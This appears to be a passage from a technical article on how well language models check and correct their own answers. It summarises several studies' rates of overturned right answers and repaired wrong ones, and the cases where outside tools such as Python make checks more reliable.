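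Stechly and colleagues ran longer loops of up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 proposed a solution, judged it in a separate call and, if it rejected the solution, tried again after being shown its own criticism. The tasks were the Game of 24 (combining four numbers to make 24), colouring the points of a graph so that no connected pair matches, and planning how to stack blocks, in plain and disguised versions. A program can check solutions to all these tasks exactly, so the researchers also ran the loop with a program as the judge.

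| Task | Valid solutions that GPT-4 rejected | Accuracy, one attempt | Accuracy, GPT-4 as judge | Accuracy, program as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 20.7% | 5% | 3% | 36% |
| Graph colouring | 95.8% | 16% | 2% | 38% |
| Stacking blocks | 15.5% | 40% | 55% | 60% |
| Stacking blocks, disguised | 97.1% | 4% | 0% | 10% |

The accuracy figures come from 100 problems per task, so the drop from 5 to 3 per cent could be chance. The large drop on graph colouring is less likely to be chance, and it is consistent with GPT-4 rejecting almost every valid colouring. Self-checking helped on the plain block problems, where GPT-4 rejected far fewer valid plans.

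In the Game of 24, GPT-4 also rejected some correct expressions after evaluating them correctly. Given expressions that equal 24, it calculated 24 for 81.6 per cent of them but accepted only 79.1 per cent, so it must have rejected at least 2.5 per cent of them after getting the right value.

A program that checks answers perfectly never rejects a right one, so a = 0, the threshold is 1 and the loop can't lower accuracy. Much of the gain came from more attempts. GPT-4 solved 42 per cent of the Game of 24 problems when the researchers asked it the same question up to 25 times, without feedback, until the program accepted an answer.

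### Which rechecks are worth their tokens

GPT-4 judged its solutions in separate calls, whereas Long and colleagues studied rechecks inside a reasoning trace. They found that 85 to 95 per cent of these only confirm what the model has already written. As a group, the rechecks still raised accuracy slightly. When the researchers interrupted every recheck they detected, average accuracy across five sets of mathematics problems fell by 1.4 to 2.5 points, depending on the model.

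Long and colleagues tried to keep the useful rechecks. They collected 10,000 earlier rechecks and had GPT-5 label each one as necessary if the recheck had found an error and unnecessary if it had not. During a new run, a small classifier detects when the model starts a recheck, and a search finds the 30 most similar cases in the collection. If more than 80 per cent of those were unnecessary, the software inserts a sentence telling the model that the result needs no further checking and that it should move on.

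The paper's abstract reports a saving of up to 20.3 per cent of tokens with accuracy maintained. In the detailed results, that figure comes from the version that interrupts every recheck, on MATH-500, where accuracy fell by 0.6 points. The selective version saved at most 16.8 per cent, and about 8 to 9 per cent on average. Its average accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +0.6 points, so it largely avoided the loss of accuracy from interrupting every recheck.

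The wording of the sentence inserted to prevent needless checking mattered. A curt "No need to check" could set off a loop of rechecks. A firmer sentence worked better but didn't always prevent loops, so the researchers also switched the detector off for three steps after each interruption.

*Think Again or Think Longer?* examines whether to call the model again after it finishes an attempt. The most elaborate prompt, which required at least two tailored checks, did best in a trial on 2,000 problems. It corrected about 65 per cent of wrong answers and made 1.5 per cent of right answers wrong. A general prompt to check every operation corrected 63 per cent of wrong answers but made 3 per cent of right answers wrong.

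The researchers then applied the elaborate request to every answer from Qwen3-4B on three tests. They report losses as a share of all problems. These shares convert to a and b as follows.

| Test | Accuracy before | a | b | Threshold | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 59.0% | 3.7% | 46% | 92% | 75.5% |
| GSM8K | 93.4% | 1.3% | 19% | 93% | 93.4% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 76.5% | 7.8% | 7.5% | 49% | 72.3% |

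The same request to recheck raised accuracy on one test, made no difference on another and lowered accuracy on the third, CommonsenseQA. The model started at only 76.5 per cent on CommonsenseQA, but rechecking still lowered its score because most of its answers were right and it was about as likely to change a right answer to a wrong one as to correct a wrong one.

Many of the repairs came from completing an unfinished attempt rather than finding a mistake. On MATH-500, 45 per cent of first attempts hit the 4,096-token limit, compared with only 38 of 1,319 on GSM8K. The second call raised accuracy on those 38 from 15.8 to 52.6 per cent but lowered it on the completed GSM8K attempts from 95.7 to 94.6 per cent.

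A program that sent answers for checking only when a check seemed likely to help avoided most of the harm. On GSM8K, it checked 3 per cent of the answers, overturned no right ones and reached 94.5 per cent accuracy. A simple rule, based mainly on signs such as whether the attempt had hit its token limit, chose cases almost as well as a trained language model. But doubling the first attempt's token limit, with no second call, gave about the same accuracy as selective checking on both mathematics tests and used fewer tokens, so when an attempt runs out of tokens, raising the limit is a better first step than checking the answer.

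### Finding the faulty step, with and without an answer key

To correct an answer, a model has to detect that the answer is wrong, locate the mistake and write a better continuation from that point. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested these abilities separately in eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. The model writes its solution one short step at a time. If the answer is judged wrong, the model identifies the first faulty step, the software deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from what remains.

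In one set of experiments, an oracle (a judge with access to the answer key) flagged wrong answers, but the models still had to find the faulty step themselves. The method improved on ordinary step-by-step reasoning by 20 to 40 per cent, although part of that gain came from writing in separate steps, before any correction.

To test how well the models located their errors, the researchers compared the models' choices with those of three stronger models. When the text was divided into separate steps, the remaining text was free of errors in about 60 to 80 per cent of cases, compared with 30 to 45 per cent for continuous text. Starting again from error-free text was two to four times as likely to produce a right answer. The stronger models all agreed on the faulty step only about half the time, so their choices are an imperfect standard.

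When the models had to judge their own answers without the answer key, the method stopped working. It overturned 10.9 per cent of right answers and repaired 6.2 per cent of wrong ones, so it would raise accuracy only if fewer than 36 per cent of the first answers were right. Taking nine judgements instead of one didn't solve the problem. When a single vote against an answer was enough to reopen it, the loop overturned 21.4 per cent of right answers and repaired 8.1 per cent of wrong ones. When all nine votes had to agree, it overturned 6.0 per cent and repaired 3.5 per cent, which put the threshold at only 37 per cent.

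The rates also changed from round to round, unlike those in the table of repeated checks. In later rounds, the models recognised fewer of the right answers and flagged more of the wrong ones. Selection may explain part of this, since the model has already rejected every answer still in the loop at least once. Either way, a right answer that survives one false rejection can still be rejected in the next round.

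Loops that used up all their rounds did worst, breaking 77.4 per cent of right answers and fixing 5.4 per cent of wrong ones. Samanta and colleagues therefore had the software return to the first answer whenever a loop hit its limit or the model rejected an answer but couldn't find a faulty step. With this safeguard, self-correction usually fixed more answers than it broke. For the farmyard with 44 legs, the same rule would bring back −2 chickens. This would preserve the sound derivation, but the user still wouldn't learn that the problem is faulty.

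### Bringing in outside tools

An external check can compute a result directly instead of relying on the model's judgment of it. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (Zou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that turns a solution into a list of claims and tests them in order, using Python and other mathematical software where a claim needs exact computation. When the method finds the first claim that fails, it gives the model the evidence, and the model reworks the solution from that point. The loop runs for at most three rounds.

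The researchers compared this with other methods on 170 competition problems, using four models with their reasoning modes switched off. The models got 42.2 per cent right at first.

| Method | a | b | Threshold | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model reflects on its answer and rewrites it (Self-Reflection) | 4.2% | 10.2% | 71% | 46.3% |
| The model writes feedback, then revises (Self-Refine) | 4.5% | 17.3% | 79% | 50.3% |
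| A program tests the final answer (ProgCo-Py) | 1.0% | 13.2% | 93% | 49.4% |
| Software helps test each claim in turn | 1.7% | 38.7% | 96% | 63.8% |

All four methods raised accuracy, as the formula predicts for models that start so far below the thresholds. The two methods that ran Python changed the fewest right answers to wrong ones, and testing each claim corrected more than twice as many wrong answers as any other method. It also used more computation, averaging 89,000 tokens per problem with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, compared with 36,000 for Self-Refine. Self-Refine did better when both methods had 40,000 tokens for corrections, but testing each claim overtook it at about 61,000.

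Checks that used outside tools still rejected some right answers. Of the 680 final outputs, 88 had failed their last check when the rounds ran out, and 18 of those were right. The software returned all 88 anyway. A controller that withheld answers that failed their last check would have lost those 18, about 4 per cent of the right answers, but would also have withheld 70 wrong ones.

Dastidar measured the effect of an external check alone. The company's software edits spreadsheets with one language model, recalculates every formula in LibreOffice, and has a second, smaller model compare the results with the task. This check caught about 20 per cent of the faulty spreadsheets, and the system repaired about 75 per cent of those, so b was about 0.15. It spoiled no correct spreadsheet. The whole system scored 11 points higher than the model alone on 400 tasks, but the check added only 1.5 of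 those points, or six tasks. The rest came from the surrounding software, instructions and other components.

### Why a different route catches more

Rereading a solution tends to leave its assumptions unchecked. One of the competition problems that Zou and colleagues used asks how many ways the numbers 1 to 7 can be arranged in a circle so that no two neighbours have a product above 20. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 28 because it wrongly assumed that 6 can't stand next to 1. Anyone who rereads the solution and accepts that assumption gets 28 again. A program that tested every arrangement against the rule found the correct answer, 56, because it didn't use the assumption.

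Rechecking by a different method lowers s, defined earlier as the chance that a slip recurs, but using software doesn't guarantee a different method. In another problem, Qwen3.6-35B had to find every remainder that a formula in n can leave when divided by 32, and its first answer left some out. In the first round of checking, Python calculated the remainders for n from 1 to 50, and the model added the missing ones it found. In the second round, Python calculated the same 50 cases, the results matched the revised list, and the answer passed. The list still lacked 28, the remainder for n = 51. Python's calculations were correct, but both checks stopped at n = 50.

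Which model makes the comparison may also matter. In a preliminary test, Dastidar had the model that edited the spreadsheet compare the recalculated values, instead of a smaller model specially trained to do so, and the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two. Dastidar attributes the drop to a model's bias towards its own work, but the smaller model's training could also explain it, and the numbers are tiny.

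The same model can verify work more accurately when it checks the output directly than when it reads a transcript of the attempt. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, tested whether GPT-5.6 Luna could pick a successful attempt from sets of five attempts at the same computer task. The model succeeded on 24 of 36 sets when it scored the transcripts, and on 30 when it ran checks on the files and programs that each attempt had left behind. The way successes were counted may favour the second method, because a tie for first place counted as a success if any of the tied attempts had passed, and ties are more likely when a method gives a few fixed verdicts instead of a fine-grained score.

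A check can also be wrong. *ClawLoop* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent built sales reports from two data files and then spent 6 of its 15 turns checking them. It recalculated the total revenue and got a figure that seemed to contradict its earlier estimate. It then added the terms one by one, got 6,984.997, and confirmed that this rounds to the 6,985.00 in the report.

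A script the agent had written to check the sorting reported an error. Some categories had the same median order value, and the task required these to be in alphabetical order. The script rejected any two equal medians without checking their alphabetical order. The agent found the fault in the script, concluded that the report was correct and left it unchanged.

In this one run, chosen as an illustration, the agent treated the failed check as evidence that either the report or the check was wrong, and it examined both. A self-verification loop lacks this step, so a model that rejects an answer of −2 chickens examines only the arithmetic.

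### The case for frequent checking on hard problems

When most answers are wrong, even a poor check can raise accuracy. If a model gets 20 per cent of problems right, a check that overturns 5 per cent of right answers (a = 0.05) and repairs 30 per cent of wrong ones (b = 0.30) raises its accuracy by 23 points, to 43 per cent. A check that overturns 30 per cent of right answers and repairs only 10 per cent of wrong ones would still raise it to 22 per cent.

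The results on hard tasks fit this. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents that carry out tasks by typing computer commands. They replayed each run up to its first complete solution, graded that solution, and compared the grade with the agent's own check. The agents almost always checked their solutions. On average, they detected 61 per cent of wrong solutions and repaired 49 per cent of those they detected, which makes b about 0.30. About 90 per cent of right solutions passed the agents' checks.

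Only 52 per cent of the solutions that passed the check were correct, so a pass was weak evidence of correctness. Accuracy still rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first complete solution and the last. The averages imply that only about three in ten first solutions were correct, which left many to fix. The gain reflects everything the agents did after the first solution, so checking may not account for all of it.

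Zou and colleagues found the same pattern within one test. Checking each claim raised accuracy by 28 points on the 82 problems that at most one of the four models had solved at first. Accuracy fell slightly on the 30 problems that all four had solved, where it couldn't have risen because the initial answers were already correct.

Hard problems also tend to have many steps, and an error in any one of them can make the answer wrong. If each of ten steps is right 95 per cent of the time, the whole chain is right about 60 per cent of the time. When every step is checked, the threshold applies to the accuracy of each step, not to that of the final answer. If the check overturns 5 per cent of correct steps (a = 0.05) and corrects 30 per cent of wrong ones (b = 0.30), it lowers the accuracy of each step from 95 to 91.75 per cent, and that of the chain from 60 to 42 per cent. If it overturned only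 0.5 per cent of correct steps, the chain's accuracy would rise to 67 per cent.

Frequent checks of intermediate steps must therefore very rarely reject correct steps, which is easier to achieve with a calculator than with a model's own judgment. Dastidar predicts that checks will help most on long chains, but doesn't yet have data that test this cleanly.

### What to do with an impossible count

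A plausibility check takes one comparison and rarely changes an ordinary right answer, since an answer such as 23 chickens doesn't look impossible. In the earlier example of 10,000 problems, leaving misreadings aside, the check flags 100 arithmetic slips and 100 correctly derived answers to ill-posed problems. If recalculation repairs 90 of the slips and correctly derived answers count as right, the check raises accuracy as long as the model abandons fewer than 90 of the 100 correctly derived answers.

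A model that keeps rechecking every impossible value, or abandons it for a more ordinary number, loses all 100 sound results and would do better without the check. If only 1 problem in 10,000 forces an impossible value, the same model corrects about 90 slips and loses one sound result. The habit can therefore look harmless, or even useful, on ordinary tests.

A plausibility check is worth running, but it shouldn't decide on its own whether the answer is correct. If a fresh calculation, preferably with a calculator, gives the same value, the model should then check the answer by starting again from the question.

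For the puzzle about ten chickens and rabbits with 44 legs, one such check is the earlier point that ten animals can have at most 40 legs. Another is to list all eleven possible combinations, from no rabbits to ten. This list covers every case, unlike the 50 remainder cases tested in Python.

The same kind of check can also show that the working is wrong. A model that swaps the totals in the original puzzle gets −76.5 rabbits every time it solves its equations. If it rereads the question and finds 35 heads, it can work out that 35 animals can have any even number of legs from 70 to 140. The puzzle's 94 legs are in that range, so a valid answer exists and the equations must be wrong.

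In the conference problem where Llama-3-8B-Instruct got −1 artists, the model could have counted the people who stayed instead of those who left. Of the 44 people, 33 stayed, and 27 of those were engineers, so six artists remained.

| What the model finds | Explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The question asks for an average, a balance or another value that needn't be a whole positive number | The plausibility rule doesn't apply | Keep the value |
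| A fresh calculation gives a different value | One of the calculations contains a slip | Find the step where they differ |
| A separate argument shows that a proper answer exists | The model misread the question or set it up wrongly | Build the equations again |
| A separate argument shows that no proper answer exists | The problem is ill-posed | Report the fault and the value that exposed it |

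If none of these checks explains the value, the model can report it as unexplained, which is more useful than repeating the same arithmetic.

No study has tested this procedure on impossible counts, and a model would still have to base its answer on what it found. But the check that settles the problem is often very short. Liao and colleagues describe a run in which the model kept verifying its equations for 3,016,226 chickens and cows with a total of 70 legs. Each animal has at least two legs, so that many would have at least 6,032,452.
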